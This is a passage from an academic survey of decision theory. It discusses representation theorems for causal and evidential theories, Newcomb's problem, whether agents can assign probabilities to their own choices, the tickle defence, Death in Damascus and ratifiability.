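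But the theorem doesn't determine which formula to use. Joyce (1999), in *Where Things Stand*, says that the constraints it places on conditional preferences and beliefs are common to both theories. The three conditions on supposition are also neutral between the theories. In Newcomb's problem, they allow the probability of a full box to be anything from 0.45 to 0.95 on the supposition that the agent takes one box, and from 0.05 to 0.55 on the supposition that she takes both. One-boxing is better if the first probability exceeds the second by more than 0.001; otherwise two-boxing is better. A one-boxer and a two-boxer can therefore both satisfy the theorem's conditions, and each can say that she maximizes expected utility.

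Joyce doesn't see this as a failure. He takes the theorem to show that evidential and causal theorists agree about value. Given an agent's beliefs and basic desires, both should say that she values a prospect by how good the news of it would be. They disagree about the standpoint from which she should judge her own acts. According to Joyce, the evidential theorist treats an act like any other information about the world, while the causal theorist treats it as a potential cause of good or bad outcomes.

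A causal theorist still needs a reason to take the second standpoint. Joyce holds that any reasonable rule must take account of what an agent believes her acts will cause, and that these beliefs can't be reduced to conditional probabilities of propositions without causal content. His 2000 paper doesn't argue for this view, and Jeffrey made several serious attempts at such a reduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites other arguments for the causal theory that start from different premises. Bacon (2022) shows that only causal decision theory maximizes the expectation of actual value, and Nielsen (2024) shows that only causal decision theory respects the value of information. An evidential theorist can accept everything in Joyce's theorem, but to resist these other arguments she has to dispute what they assume about value or information.

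## Theorems that start from preferences over interventions and conditionals

In Armendt's and Joyce's theories, an agent's causal beliefs show up indirectly in how she values an act under a hypothesis or which possibilities she counts as similar. Other theorems change what the agent ranks. In some, she ranks interventions, such as setting an interest rate, and the aim is to infer her causal beliefs from her ranking. In others, she ranks conditionals, such as "if it rains, the trip is off", so that one ranking covers both Savage's acts and Jeffrey's propositions.

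### Causal models and interventions

A causal model consists of variables linked by equations. Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model. Every other variable is endogenous and has an equation that gives its value in terms of other variables. A context is an assignment of values to all the exogenous variables. If the equations aren't circular, the context determines the value of every endogenous variable.

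Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Making*, use the US Federal Reserve as an example. Each variable is either high (1) or low (0):

inflation = 1 − rate

employment = 1 − rate × (1 − growth)

rate = previous rate

Growth and the previous rate are exogenous, and the bank's utility is 2 × employment − inflation.

An intervention on an endogenous variable replaces its equation with a chosen value and leaves the other equations alone. In Pearl's notation, do[rate ← 1] sets the interest rate high. This changes inflation, which depends on the rate, but it doesn't change the previous rate. Someone who merely observes a high rate, however, can infer that the previous rate was high.

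If growth is high, a high rate gives the bank a utility of 2 and a low rate gives it 1. If growth is low, a high rate gives it 0 and a low rate gives it 1. Let g be the probability of high growth. A high rate then has an expected utility of 2g and a low rate has 1, so the bank should set a high rate if g is above one half. The conditional intervention "if growth is high then do[rate ← 1], else do[rate ← 0]" has an expected utility of 1 + g, which is at least as good as either.

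### From a ranking of interventions to a causal model

Halpern and Piermont reverse this reasoning. They start with an agent's ranking of all interventions, including conditional ones, and derive the equations.

The derivation relies on a test for what the agent thinks an intervention would bring about. Suppose she has a complete description of how things stand, and she is indifferent between setting the rate high and setting the rate high while also setting inflation low. This suggests she thinks inflation would be low anyway if the rate were set high. In general, setting Y to y "results in" Z = z for her if she is indifferent to also setting Z to z.

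One of the five axioms is Cancellation. Suppose two lists of actions, A₁, …, Aₙ and B₁, …, Bₙ, prescribe the same interventions under every complete description of the world, though perhaps in a different order. If the agent likes each of A₁ to Aₙ₋₁ at least as much as the B with the same index, she must like Bₙ at least as much as Aₙ. Cancellation implies transitivity and a version of the sure-thing principle.

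The other axioms mostly correspond to principles about counterfactuals, which are statements about what would be true if something else were true. Definiteness requires that after any intervention, each remaining variable has some value that passes the test. Centeredness requires that setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing. Recursivity rules out causal circles. Model uniqueness requires that she treat at most one complete description as possible for each context, so she can be uncertain about the context but not about the equations. We can still represent doubt about an equation by treating it as doubt about the context. For example, if the bank doubts that interest rates affect inflation, we can add an exogenous "switch" and write inflation = 1 − rate × switch, so that the bank is uncertain about the switch instead of the equation.

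If her preferences satisfy the axioms, there are a causal model, a probability function P over contexts and a utility function u such that she ranks actions by

Σ P(context) · u(how the action leaves the world in that context)

As in Savage's formula, the probabilities are the same for every action.

An agent's preferences may not determine a unique causal model. Suppose a patient thinks a drug would turn her brown hair grey, and she is indifferent between grey and white hair, so her preferences would be the same if she thought the drug would turn her hair white. Halpern and Piermont prove that the model is unique, setting aside contexts the agent treats as impossible, if only one value of each variable ever passes the test.

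Preferences constrain the probabilities much less. Utility can depend on the context, which no intervention can change, so we can rescale utilities to offset a change in probabilities, as in Savage's theory when utilities depend on the state. If the bank's preferences fit a 0.5 probability of high growth, they also fit a probability of 0.2, provided we multiply its utilities under high growth by 2.5 and those under low growth by 0.625. So a ranking can reveal an agent's causal beliefs without revealing her probabilities.

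### Newcomb's problem as a choice between interventions

To model Newcomb's problem, let the exogenous variables be the agent's disposition and whether the being misreads it. The agent is equally likely to be disposed to take one box or both, and the being misreads 10% of people of either kind. The box is full if the being reads her as a one-boxer, and unless something intervenes, she takes what she is disposed to take. The being is then right 90% of the time, so her choice is correlated with the box's contents, as usual.

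An intervention on the choice replaces only the equation for the choice, so the box has a 0.5 probability of being full whatever she sets:

| Action | Value |
|---|---|
| Set the choice to one box | 500,000 |
| Set the choice to both boxes | 501,000 |
| Don't intervene | 500,500 |
| If the box is full set both, else set one | 500,500 |

The last row is Mix, from the argument against the one-boxer. Mix is easy to value as a conditional intervention because the contents don't change.

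Suppose an agent nevertheless ranks setting one box above setting both. If she would rather set both under every complete description that she treats as possible, she violates Cancellation, because we can switch her action from one box to both under one description at a time, and each switch is an improvement. If she satisfies the axioms, then in some context either her utility function is higher for $1,000,000 than for $1,001,000, or the contents depend on her choice in her causal model. Neither is true of a one-boxer who wants money and knows the story, so she violates the axioms.

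Two-boxing therefore follows from what the agent ranks, once she accepts that her choice has no influence on the box. But an evidential theorist can accept the whole table and still take one box. She can agree that if something outside her set her choice, two boxes would be the better setting, but she doesn't think her own choice is an intervention of that kind.

### Bets after an intervention

Schenone (2017), in *Causality*, uses preferences to define causation. The agent first picks a policy, which sets some variables and leaves the rest to nature, and then bets on the variables she left alone. In one example, an analyst bets on whether a Mr Kane will earn more than $100,000 a year. She can infer something about his ability if she observes that he chose to get a degree, but not if she forced him to get one, so her bets may differ even though he has a degree in both cases.

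Under Schenone's definition, education causes earnings if the agent's bets on earnings depend on how she sets education when every other variable is held fixed. The axioms rule out causal cycles, require each cause to carry information that the other causes don't, and require two variables to be independent given their causes if neither causes the other. If the axioms hold, exactly one graph, with arrows from causes to effects, represents her beliefs. With a further axiom, her beliefs after an intervention match the probabilities in Pearl's theory. Schenone assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility when betting, and lets the reader choose the axioms that imply this.

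In Newcomb's problem, an agent who sees somebody take one box might pay up to $90 for a bet that pays $100 if the opaque box is full. If she saw them take both, she would pay only up to $10. If she set the person's choice herself, she would pay up to $50 either way, so she doesn't think the choice affects what is in the box. A one-boxer and a two-boxer can both bet like this, because Schenone's axioms restrict an agent's bets under each policy but not her preference between policies.

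### Actions that leave details open

An action can also be less precise than setting a variable to a value. In *Language-based Decisions*, Bjorndahl and Halpern (2021) let the agent rank actions of the form do(φ), which means making φ true, where φ is any sentence from a given set. One such action is raising the minimum wage to $15. This description leaves open whether firms close or jobs disappear, so the agent has to fill in the rest.

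The theorem represents her as moving from each state to the closest state in which φ is true, much as imaging does, but her preferences determine what counts as closest. Let W, X and Y be complete descriptions of the world. X is at least as close to W as Y is if, given W, she is indifferent between making "X or Y" true and making X true. The axioms are Cancellation, a version of centeredness, the transitivity of closeness, and a condition that a sufficiently detailed description of the current state resolves any ambiguity in an action.

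Suppose the current description is "both boxes, and the opaque box is empty". A causal theorist is indifferent between do(one box) and do(one box and empty). Another agent might be indifferent between do(one box) and do(one box and full), because she holds fixed the accuracy of the prediction instead of the contents of the box. Both can satisfy the axioms, and the second takes one box. So this theorem allows one-boxing, but only by describing the agent as thinking that taking one box moves her to a state where the box is full.

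Again, the probabilities are largely arbitrary. In the proof, Bjorndahl and Halpern choose any probabilities that give each complete description a positive chance, then adjust the utilities to fit. *Sequential Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2023) extends the theorem to sequences of actions. Halpern and Piermont say the two approaches should then differ. In a causal model, setting Y and then Z is the same as setting Z and then Y, but with closest states the order can matter, because each step changes which states are close.

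### Bradley's conditionals

Bradley's theorems instead extend Jeffrey's ranking of news to conditionals. The first, in *A representation theorem for a decision theory with conditionals* (Bradley 1998), yields a unique probability function. *A unified Bayesian decision theory* (Bradley 2007) uses conditionals to bring Savage's theory into the same framework. There, a Savage act such as "if it is sunny she swims, and if it isn't she reads" is a conjunction of conditionals, so the agent can rank it alongside "it is sunny" or "she swims".

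Besides completeness, transitivity and Jeffrey's averaging axiom, the axioms include a version of the sure-thing principle and a rule for comparing conditionals. The rule is that she prefers "if E then C" to "if E then D" exactly when she prefers "E and C" to "E and D". Unlike Savage's P3, this lets her preference between C and D depend on E. With some structural axioms, her preferences then fit both Jeffrey's formula for desirability and a version of Savage's. If E₁ and E₂ are incompatible and one of them must be true, then

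Des(if E₁ then C₁, and if E₂ then C₂) = P(E₁) · Des(E₁ & C₁) + P(E₂) · Des(E₂ & C₂)

This differs from Savage's own formula only in that the value of an outcome can vary with the state.

Conditionals make the probabilities unique because they let the agent attach a prize to an event. For the football fan, a win has desirability 1 and a loss −1. Suppose a win together with a prize has desirability 3, and the news "if the team wins, you get the prize" has desirability 1. The news adds 2 to the value of a win but is worth only 1 overall, so the probability of a win must be 1/2.

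The theory also has drawbacks. It implies that an agent's confidence in "if X then Y" equals P(Y | X), a principle named after the philosopher Ernest Adams. Lewis and others proved that this can't be true in general if conditionals obey ordinary logic and probability, so Bradley gives up some of the ordinary logic. The theory also needs a structural condition called mitigation, which requires that for any two prospects, some further circumstance would make the first exactly as desirable as the second. Bradley admits that this condition is strong, but thinks it only makes the proof easier.

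In Newcomb's problem, suppose again that the agent is equally likely to take one box or both. If desirability goes by money, the two formulas give:

| Prospect | Desirability |
|---|---|
| She takes one box | 900,000 |
| She takes both boxes | 101,000 |
| If full she takes one, and if empty she takes one | 500,000 |
| If full she takes both, and if empty she takes both | 501,000 |

The first two rows use Jeffrey's formula, and the last two use Savage's. The same agent has all four attitudes without conflict. News that she takes one box is evidence that the box is full, but the conditionals in the third row don't change the weight she gives to "full".

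Bradley concludes that Savage's and Jeffrey's formulas apply to different prospects, so the two theories are not rivals. But "she takes one box" and "she takes one box if it is full and also if it is empty" seem to describe the same behaviour, and the agent has to decide which ranking to act on. Bradley's theorem doesn't determine which, and Bradley doubts that we should read these preferences as choices. Conditionals could instead favour the causal side. Cantwell (2013), in *Conditionals in causal decision theory*, argues that a branching-time account of "if" gives conditionals probabilities that suit a causal formula.

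### Can a predicted choice be an intervention?

In 1994 Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour suggested that evidential and causal theorists agree about how to calculate expected utility, and that their dispute is about what happens when somebody chooses. Both should use conditional probabilities, but causal theorists condition on an intervention and evidential theorists condition on an ordinary act. In *Intervening is Conditioning*, Huber makes the related formal point that we can treat probabilities after an intervention as conditional probabilities of a certain kind.

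An intervention in this technical sense requires a cause of the act that is independent of the act's other causes. Schwarz, in *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, objects that there may be no such cause. Suppose the agent's disposition fully determines her choice, and the being sometimes errs only because its evidence about her disposition is imperfect. Then nothing can make her choose against her disposition. She still has a decision to make, as a robot would, and Schwarz thinks a decision theory shouldn't require her to have a stronger kind of freedom.

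This objection is hardest to avoid if the being predicted how she would deliberate. Her deliberation then produces her choice in the way the being foresaw, so she can't treat the choice as having bypassed her deliberation. Random electrical fluctuations in her muscles would count as an intervention if they made her take one box whatever she was disposed to do. But she doesn't control them, so it would be odd to evaluate her options by supposing that they occur.

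She could instead imagine setting the disposition, if we make it endogenous. This would change both the prediction and the choice, so one-boxing would rank higher, as it does when she ranks policies before the prediction. Functional decision theory recommends something similar when the being runs a copy of her reasoning. A causal theorist will reply that the being examined her past disposition, which she can't set now.

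An agent might also be unsure whether her choice is an intervention. If she averages the two calculations, her threshold for one-boxing is 1 chance in 800, the same as for someone who is unsure whether her choice affects the contents of the box. But a causal theorist has no reason to average them, because a choice that isn't an intervention still doesn't affect the contents.

Treating choices as interventions doesn't always remove their correlation with the world. Schwarz develops an example from Reuben Stern in which an agent is equally confident in two causal hypotheses. An intervention and a good outcome each have a chance of 0.9 on the first hypothesis and 0.1 on the second. The intervention and the outcome are independent on both hypotheses, but the intervention is evidence for the first, so it raises her probability of the good outcome from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Stern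 proposes calculating expected utility separately under each hypothesis, then averaging the results using the hypotheses' unconditional probabilities. Halpern and Piermont's formula avoids the problem in a similar way, because it uses the same probabilities for every action.

Schwarz points out that this remedy makes interventions unnecessary. If the causal hypotheses are that the box is certainly full and that it is certainly empty, taking both boxes is better under each, even if we condition on the ordinary act. This is Lewis's theory, with causal models as the dependency hypotheses. So a causal theorist can take both boxes without believing that her choice was unaffected by its usual causes, though she then needs Lewis's reasons for holding the contents fixed.

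Correlation can also return if the agent has evidence about what she will choose. Stern, in *An Interventionist’s Guide to Exotic Choice*, compares this to getting food poisoning after eating at two restaurants, where learning that lunch was fine makes it more likely that dinner caused the illness. Now suppose a reliable oracle tells the Newcomb agent that she will take one box. The opaque box is 90% likely to be full if she doesn't intervene, since her disposition must then be responsible for her choice, but 50% likely if she does, since her disposition is still unknown. Stern keeps the causal verdicts here by changing how the agent updates on this evidence, but thinks this requires a different conception of choice.

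Eells argues that self-knowledge removes the correlation without any outside cause. Critics have disputed this using models of deliberation in which the agent's inclinations change as she thinks. Huttegger argues in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that Eells's approach can work on an adequate understanding of rational deliberation, but calls the proposal modest. If so, deliberation alone would break the correlation, and an evidential theorist would take both boxes too.

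## Can an agent assign probabilities to her own choices?

Many of the calculations so far used 0.5 as the agent's probability that she will take one box in Newcomb's problem. Spohn and the philosopher Isaac Levi deny that she should have any such probability while she is still deciding. If they are right, Jeffrey's theory and several causal theories rely on probabilities that a deliberating agent should not have. Even if she should have them, a different difficulty arises because they change as she deliberates, and in some problems her ranking of the acts changes with them.

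### A bet on one's own choice

Decision theorists often measure how likely someone thinks an event is by what she would pay for a bet on it. Suppose we offer a two-boxer $2,000 if she takes only one box. Leaving the other box costs her $1,000, so if she buys this bet for less than $1,000, she can take one box and come out ahead. Her top price is therefore half the prize, but that doesn't mean she thought she had a 50% chance of taking one box. Other prizes give other fractions:

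| Prize for taking one box | Most she would pay | Price divided by prize |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | $0 | 0 |
| $2,000 | $1,000 | 0.5 |
| $10,000 | $9,000 | 0.9 |

These prices depend only on what it costs her to take one box, and a large enough prize changes what she does. If Savage's events included her own choices, she would also violate P4, because she would rather stake a $500 prize on a fair coin than on her taking one box, but would have the opposite preference for a $10,000 prize.

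In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) argues against an agent assigning probabilities to her options while she is choosing between them. Suppose she prefers option a to option b, and we offer her a bet that pays if she chooses a. She can buy the bet and then choose a, so any price below the full prize is worth paying. If the prices she would pay measured her probabilities, she would be certain that she will choose a. But Levi holds that people can deliberate only between options they regard as seriously possible. Once she is certain of a, b is no longer an option, so her only options are the ones she would rationally choose. A theory of rational choice would then never rule out any of her options, a result Levi avoids by rejecting these probabilities.

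Levi acknowledges that the argument assumes betting prices and probabilities coincide. Wlodek Rabinowicz replied that when offering a bet influences the event, the price stops measuring the probability, but the agent may still have one. Levi answers, and Spohn agrees, that a probability is useless in deliberation if she can't use it to calculate expected values. The restriction on assigning probabilities to her own choices covers only the current decision, so she can still predict what she will do next year.

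### Which theorems need act probabilities

Savage's theorem assigns probabilities only to sets of states, so acts don't have any. In Jeffrey's theory, "she takes one box" is a proposition like any other, and Bolker's theorem assigns it a probability. Levi concludes on this ground that the theory is unacceptable as a logic of decision. Armendt's and Joyce's theorems also assign probabilities to propositions about acts. Karni's theorem is less open to this objection, because it assigns probabilities to effects under each action but not to the actions themselves.

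Evidential decision theory could do without Bolker's theorem. It needs only the conditional probabilities of a full box, 0.9 given one-boxing and 0.1 given two-boxing. We can treat these as basic instead of defining them as ratios that involve the probability of one-boxing. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) attributes this view of conditional belief to Ramsey.

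But act probabilities return if the agent also has an unconditional probability that the box is full, because the laws of probability require

P(full) = 0.9 × P(one box) + 0.1 × P(both boxes)

If she thinks the box is 50% likely to be full, she must think she is 50% likely to take one box. If she thinks it is 74% likely to be full, she must think she is 80% likely to take one box. Spohn accepted that an agent without probabilities for her acts has none for anything she thinks is correlated with them. Savage's theorem therefore avoids the problem only if the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, and "box full" and "box empty" aren't. The causal theorist doesn't need P(full) in Newcomb's problem, since two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever P(full) is, but she does need probabilities for the states in problems where neither act dominates.

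### Joyce's replies

Joyce answers Levi in *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002). Causal decision theory doesn't require act probabilities, because its formula uses only the probabilities of dependency hypotheses. A deliberating agent may still have act probabilities, and the betting argument shows only that they are hard to measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a bet on one's own act to a thermometer that changes the temperature of the liquid it measures.

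Joyce agrees that "I will probably do this, so I should" is bad reasoning. But we can prevent it by keeping an act's probability out of the calculation of its value, while still letting the agent assign the act a probability.

Joyce also thinks we need act probabilities to explain how deliberation leads to action. An agent who regards an act as under her control is certain that she will perform it if she decides to. Her opinion about what she will do therefore depends on her opinion about what she will decide, and having that opinion can make it true. As one option starts to look better, she becomes more confident that she will decide on it, and this growing confidence is part of deciding. She usually stops deliberating when she is certain what she will decide.

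Joyce stated a principle of evidential autonomy in 2007, which says that a free agent who is still deliberating may set aside any evidence she already had about what she will choose. Suppose someone has ordered fish on each of her last fifty visits to a restaurant. Her friends should expect her to order fish again, but she can disregard the record and be sure of having soup as soon as she decides on it. Joyce uses the principle against Jeffrey's suggestion that Newcomb's problem is not a real decision. However strong the agent's earlier evidence about which boxes she will take, her decision gives her new evidence that can outweigh it.

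Liu and Price think Joyce and Levi disagree mostly about words. Ramsey distinguished things we are trying to find out from things we have the power to make true. On that view, an agent forms a belief about what she will do only after forming the intention to do it, whereas Joyce counts the intention itself as partly a belief. Both sides agree that while she is choosing, her past behaviour doesn't dictate what she should expect herself to do.

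This may settle the dispute about belief, but it leaves a difficulty for Bolker's theorem. If the agent goes from 50% to 90% sure that she will take one box, the desirability of "the prediction is wrong" falls from 500,500 to 100,100, as we saw earlier. So her ranking of propositions depends partly on how close she is to deciding. Autonomy doesn't remove the correlation between her choice and the box's contents either. As she becomes surer that she will take one box, she also becomes surer that it is full.

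### Beliefs that Savage's theorem leaves out

Savage's theory assigns no probabilities to acts, which is a disadvantage for anyone who uses the theorem to defend probabilism, the view that a rational agent's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. The defence assumes that rational preferences satisfy Savage's axioms and that the resulting probability function accurately describes the agent's beliefs. Even if both assumptions are true, that function assigns probabilities only to sets of states.

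"She takes one box" is not a set of states, because each state is compatible with either act. "She leaves with exactly $1,000,000" is not a set of states either, because in the state "box full" it is true if she takes one box but false if she takes both. She could be 80% confident that she will take one box and 80% confident that she will take both, and still satisfy every axiom.

Savage-style theorems that let acts change the probabilities of states have the same gap. It arises whenever some state is compatible with both performing and not performing an act. Without such a state, every state would determine what the agent does, and we couldn't compare her options within a state.

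Followers of Spohn and Levi can reply that a deliberating agent has no beliefs about her options, so nothing is missing. But on this view, someone deciding whether to cook would have no opinion about whether she will eat tonight, if that depends on her decision. She may have had an opinion this morning, and she will have one again once she has decided. The usual Bayesian rule for changing beliefs, which is to condition on new evidence, doesn't allow a probability to vanish and reappear. Jeffrey's algebra does include acts and outcomes, but a defender of probabilism would still have to show that it includes everything the agent has beliefs about.

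### The tickle defence

Suppose the agent does have probabilities for her acts. Eells argued that if she knows herself well enough, her choice is not evidence about the state, so evidential decision theory recommends two-boxing. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, after an imaginary agent who feels a tickle in a finger exactly when the million is in the box. Once she has felt it, she learns nothing more about the box from her choice.

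Eells assumes that the choice and the prediction have a common cause C, and that C can affect the choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires. Let T be a full description of these. Then, as *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* sets out the argument, for any act A

P(A | T & C) = P(A | T & not-C)

If she is certain of T, conditioning on it changes nothing, so A is equally probable with or without C. Probabilistic independence is symmetrical, so C is also equally probable whether or not she does A. If her act was evidence about the state only because it was evidence about C, it is no longer evidence about the state.

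For example, suppose half of all people are initially inclined to take one box and half to take both, and 90% of each group follow their inclination. The being detects inclinations perfectly and fills the box only for the first group. Someone who doesn't know her own inclination should think the box is 90% likely to be full if she takes one and 10% likely if she takes both. But if she notices her inclination, she knows whether the box is full, and she gets $1,000 more by taking both whether it is full ($1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000) or empty ($1,000 instead of nothing).

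Lewis objected that some agents lack this self-knowledge. Paul Horwich pointed out that even an agent who knows her beliefs and desires may not know how they produce her choice, and may doubt that she maximizes expected utility. Her choice could then still give her evidence about the prediction. Howard Sobel added that even when the defence recommends the right choice, it does so for the wrong reason.

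The common cause might also affect which decision rule people use. Eells thought this couldn't happen among rational agents. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, replies that people who try to be rational can still make mistakes about decision theory, and that these mistakes persist, as shown by the long dispute over Newcomb's problem. The objection is especially strong there, because everyone wants money and has the same information about the set-up. If two people choose differently, they are probably reasoning differently, and an agent can't tell how her reasoning will end just by noticing that she wants money.

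### Huttegger's version

Huttegger tries to answer such objections with a model in which self-knowledge develops during deliberation. The model builds on one by Skyrms, in which the agent moves towards whichever act currently has the higher expected utility and then recalculates. An evidential theorist who starts undecided in Skyrms's model ends up most likely to take one box, but keeps some probability of taking both.

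Huttegger adds a second process. As the agent learns more about her own reasoning, the probability of a full box given one-boxing and its probability given two-boxing move towards each other, whichever act she is leaning towards. Once they are equal, they stay equal. She then uses the same probability for both acts, as a causal theorist does, and deliberation leads her to take both boxes.

Her preference changes only when the two probabilities are almost equal. If they are 0.51 and 0.49, one-boxing is worth 510,000 and two-boxing 491,000. If they are 0.5004 and 0.4996, one-boxing is worth 500,400 and two-boxing 500,600, so she prefers two-boxing. An agent who understands herself fairly well but not completely may therefore take one box.

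Huttegger doesn't claim that deliberation always removes the correlation. It won't if the being knows more than the agent does about how she makes decisions. The model fits best when her beliefs, desires and decision rule alone determine her act, and deliberation reveals them to her.

### Predictors that sort people into groups

Neal describes predictors that someone could build with present-day technology, and works out what a participant would need to know to remove the correlation. The predictor sorts people into groups by such things as education or brain volume, and estimates from trials what fraction of each group takes one box. In one example there are two groups:

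| | Share of participants | Fraction who take one box | Chance that the predictor fills the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80% | 5% | 13.9% |
| Group 2 | 20% | 55% | 100% |

The predictor is right about 77% of the time, both for people who take one box and for people who take two. If a participant knows this table and her own group, which is group 1, the box is 13.9% likely to be full whatever she takes, and under both theories she should take both boxes. If she doesn't know her group, the box is 77% likely to be full if she takes one and 23% likely if she takes both. The evidential values are then 770,000 for taking one box and 231,000 for taking both, so the theories favor different choices.

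She can't work out her group from her beliefs and desires if it depends on her brain volume or on a gene. Even knowing her group may not help. Suppose the groups are equally large and she has no idea which contains more one-boxers. Neal shows that if the predictor is 70% accurate, she should then think it 70% likely to be right about her whichever choice she makes. So she doesn't need to be irrational or unreflective for the correlation to remain. She only has to lack some information that the predictor has. (Neal, however, thinks that the causal theory is correct and that she should take both boxes.)

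### Death in Damascus

In Newcomb's problem, the causal theorist's ranking of the acts stays the same while she deliberates. It doesn't in a problem that Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978. A woman in Damascus learns that Death is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo, and she will survive only if Death goes to the other city. Death has already predicted her choice and is 99% reliable. In *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, survival is worth 10 and fleeing costs 1:

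| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 10 |
| Flee | 9 | −1 |

An evidential theorist stays. Staying is worth 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, and fleeing is worth 0.01 × 9 + 0.99 × (−1) = −0.9. She will probably die either way, so she avoids the journey.

A causal theorist needs the unconditional probability p that Death is in Aleppo. Staying is worth 10p and fleeing is worth 9(1 − p) − p = 9 − 10p. But p depends on how likely she thinks she is to flee. If that probability is f, then p = 0.99f + 0.01(1 − f), which gives:

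| Probability that she flees | Probability that Death is in Aleppo | Value of staying | Value of fleeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 8.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.206 | 2.06 | 6.94 |
| 0.449 | 0.45 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.794 | 7.94 | 1.06 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 9.9 | −0.9 |

Whether she is inclined to stay or flee, the other option looks better. Joyce's reply that causal decision theory doesn't require act probabilities is less helpful here, because although the formula uses only p, p determines f when the predictor is this reliable.

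The tickle defence doesn't make evidential and causal decision theory agree either. Suppose the probability that Death is in Aleppo starts at 0.99 given that the agent flees and 0.01 given that she stays, and deliberation moves both figures towards their average of 0.5. At 0.5, staying is worth 5 and fleeing is worth 4, so an evidential theorist is certain to stay. On Skyrms's model, a causal theorist ends up with about a 0.449 probability of fleeing. (*Metatickles* gives 0.474, which doesn't match its own payoffs.) The evidential theorist could reach the same probability only if her deliberation followed a very particular path.

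### Which ranking does a theorem represent?

A representation theorem applies to an agent's preferences at one time. When our causal theorist is 20% likely to flee, Savage's theorem can represent her as assigning Death in Aleppo a probability of 0.206 and preferring to flee. When she is 80% likely to flee, it can represent her as assigning that state 0.794 and preferring to stay. Her preferences can satisfy the axioms on each occasion, but they will look inconsistent if an observer combines answers she gave at different moments. The axioms also don't determine which of these rankings she should act on.

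On one view, she should act on the ranking she has at the equilibrium of deliberation, when further calculation no longer changes her probabilities. Frank Arntzenius and Joyce both defend versions of this view. At equilibrium, staying and fleeing each have an expected utility of 4.5, so she is indifferent and can't use expected utility to choose between them. She may also regret whichever act she performs. Arntzenius thinks this regret counts against the act's rationality, but Joyce denies this. Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood reject both versions because they think deliberation should settle on an option.

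Jeffrey's answer was ratifiability, a condition he added in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*. A decision is ratifiable if the chosen act still has the highest expected utility given the probabilities the agent would have after deciding on it. In Newcomb's problem only two-boxing is ratifiable, because taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whichever choice she has decided on. Jeffrey hoped ratifiability would yield the causal verdict without mentioning causation, but Joyce argues that the reason for wanting ratifiable decisions is itself causal.

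Neither staying nor fleeing is ratifiable in Death in Damascus. If the agent decides to flee, staying is worth 9.9 and fleeing is worth −0.9. If she decides to stay, fleeing is worth 8.9 and staying is worth 0.1. In each case she prefers one act under the hypothesis that she performs the other, as in Armendt's theory.

A random device can help. If fleeing carried no penalty and Death couldn't predict the toss of a fair coin, she could let the coin decide. If Death were then equally likely to be in either city, staying and fleeing would each be worth 5, and she would have no reason to change her mind. Since fleeing lowers her payoff by 1, she needs a device that makes Death 45% likely to be in Aleppo. But there may be no such device, or Death may have a rule for people who randomize. In Newcomb's problem, for instance, Nozick stipulated that the being leaves the box empty if it predicts that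 the agent will choose at random.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gallow and David Barnett propose comparing options by their degrees of ratifiability. To score one of two options, we suppose that the agent chooses it and subtract the other option's value from its value. Staying scores 0.1 − 8.9 = −8.8 and fleeing scores −0.9 − 9.9 = −10.8, so she should stay. The scores don't depend on how likely she thinks she is to flee, so this ranking doesn't change as she deliberates. Jack Spencer objects that the proposal sometimes forbids the option an agent will in fact choose, even when it has better prospects than every alternative given that she chooses it.

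Stability of this kind may also conflict with Savage's axioms. Gallow argues that a decision theory without the instability must reject the sure-thing principle. If so, an agent who follows such a theory will have a ranking that doesn't shift as she makes up her mind, but Savage's theorem won't apply to it.

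## Does satisfying the axioms make maximizing expected utility rational?

Philosophers have often argued that an agent ought to maximize expected utility if her preferences are stable and satisfy all of Savage's axioms. They reason that a rational agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, so by Savage's theorem there are a probability function P and a utility function u such that expected utility, calculated from P and u, ranks her options as she does. They take P to give her degrees of belief and u to give the strength of her desires. They conclude that her degrees of belief obey the laws of probability and that she prefers whatever has the highest expected utility.

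The theorem proves only that the agent's preferences match those of some possible expected utility maximizer. To conclude that P and u describe what she actually believes and wants, we need a further assumption, which Meacham and Weisberg call Representation Accuracy.

### Other beliefs and rules that fit the same preferences

Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, points out that preferences satisfying the axioms also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. Suppose P and u fit an agent's preferences, and define a new function on a scale from 1 to 10:

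b(X) = 1 + 9 · P(X)

If a coin is fair, b gives heads 5.5 and tails 5.5. These add up to 11, but b gives "heads or tails" only 10, so it isn't additive as a probability function has to be. Dividing by 10 doesn't help, since 0.55 and 0.55 add up to 1.1. Now suppose the agent ranks each act f by

Σ [b(S) − 1] · u(f(S))

Because b(S) − 1 equals 9 · P(S), this sum is nine times the act's expected utility, so it ranks all acts in the same order. We could therefore describe her as having beliefs that aren't probabilities and following a rule other than maximizing expected utility, and that description would fit every choice she made.

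A natural reply is that b and P measure the same thing in different units, as Fahrenheit and Celsius do. *Realism and representations in decision theory* argues that anyone who thinks degrees of belief are real has to say whether this is right. Until we know which descriptions differ only in notation, it is unclear what we are claiming about her when we describe her with probabilities.

Some rival descriptions differ in more than notation. In Jeffrey's theory, the football fan's preferences fitted both a 75% and a 25% chance that her team would win, and someone who expects a win has a different opinion from someone who expects a loss. Even Savage's axioms allow the same preferences to fit different probabilities if utilities can vary with the state. A defender could say we should choose the simplest description, but that argument relies on simplicity as well as the theorem.

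### Why the theorem can't define her beliefs

In *Rejecting Representationalism*, a preprint of their 2011 paper, Meacham and Weisberg imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximizes expected utility, and that his beliefs and desires then change to those of his enemy Moriarty while his preferences stay the same. The theorem still assigns him the same P and u, which no longer match his beliefs and desires.

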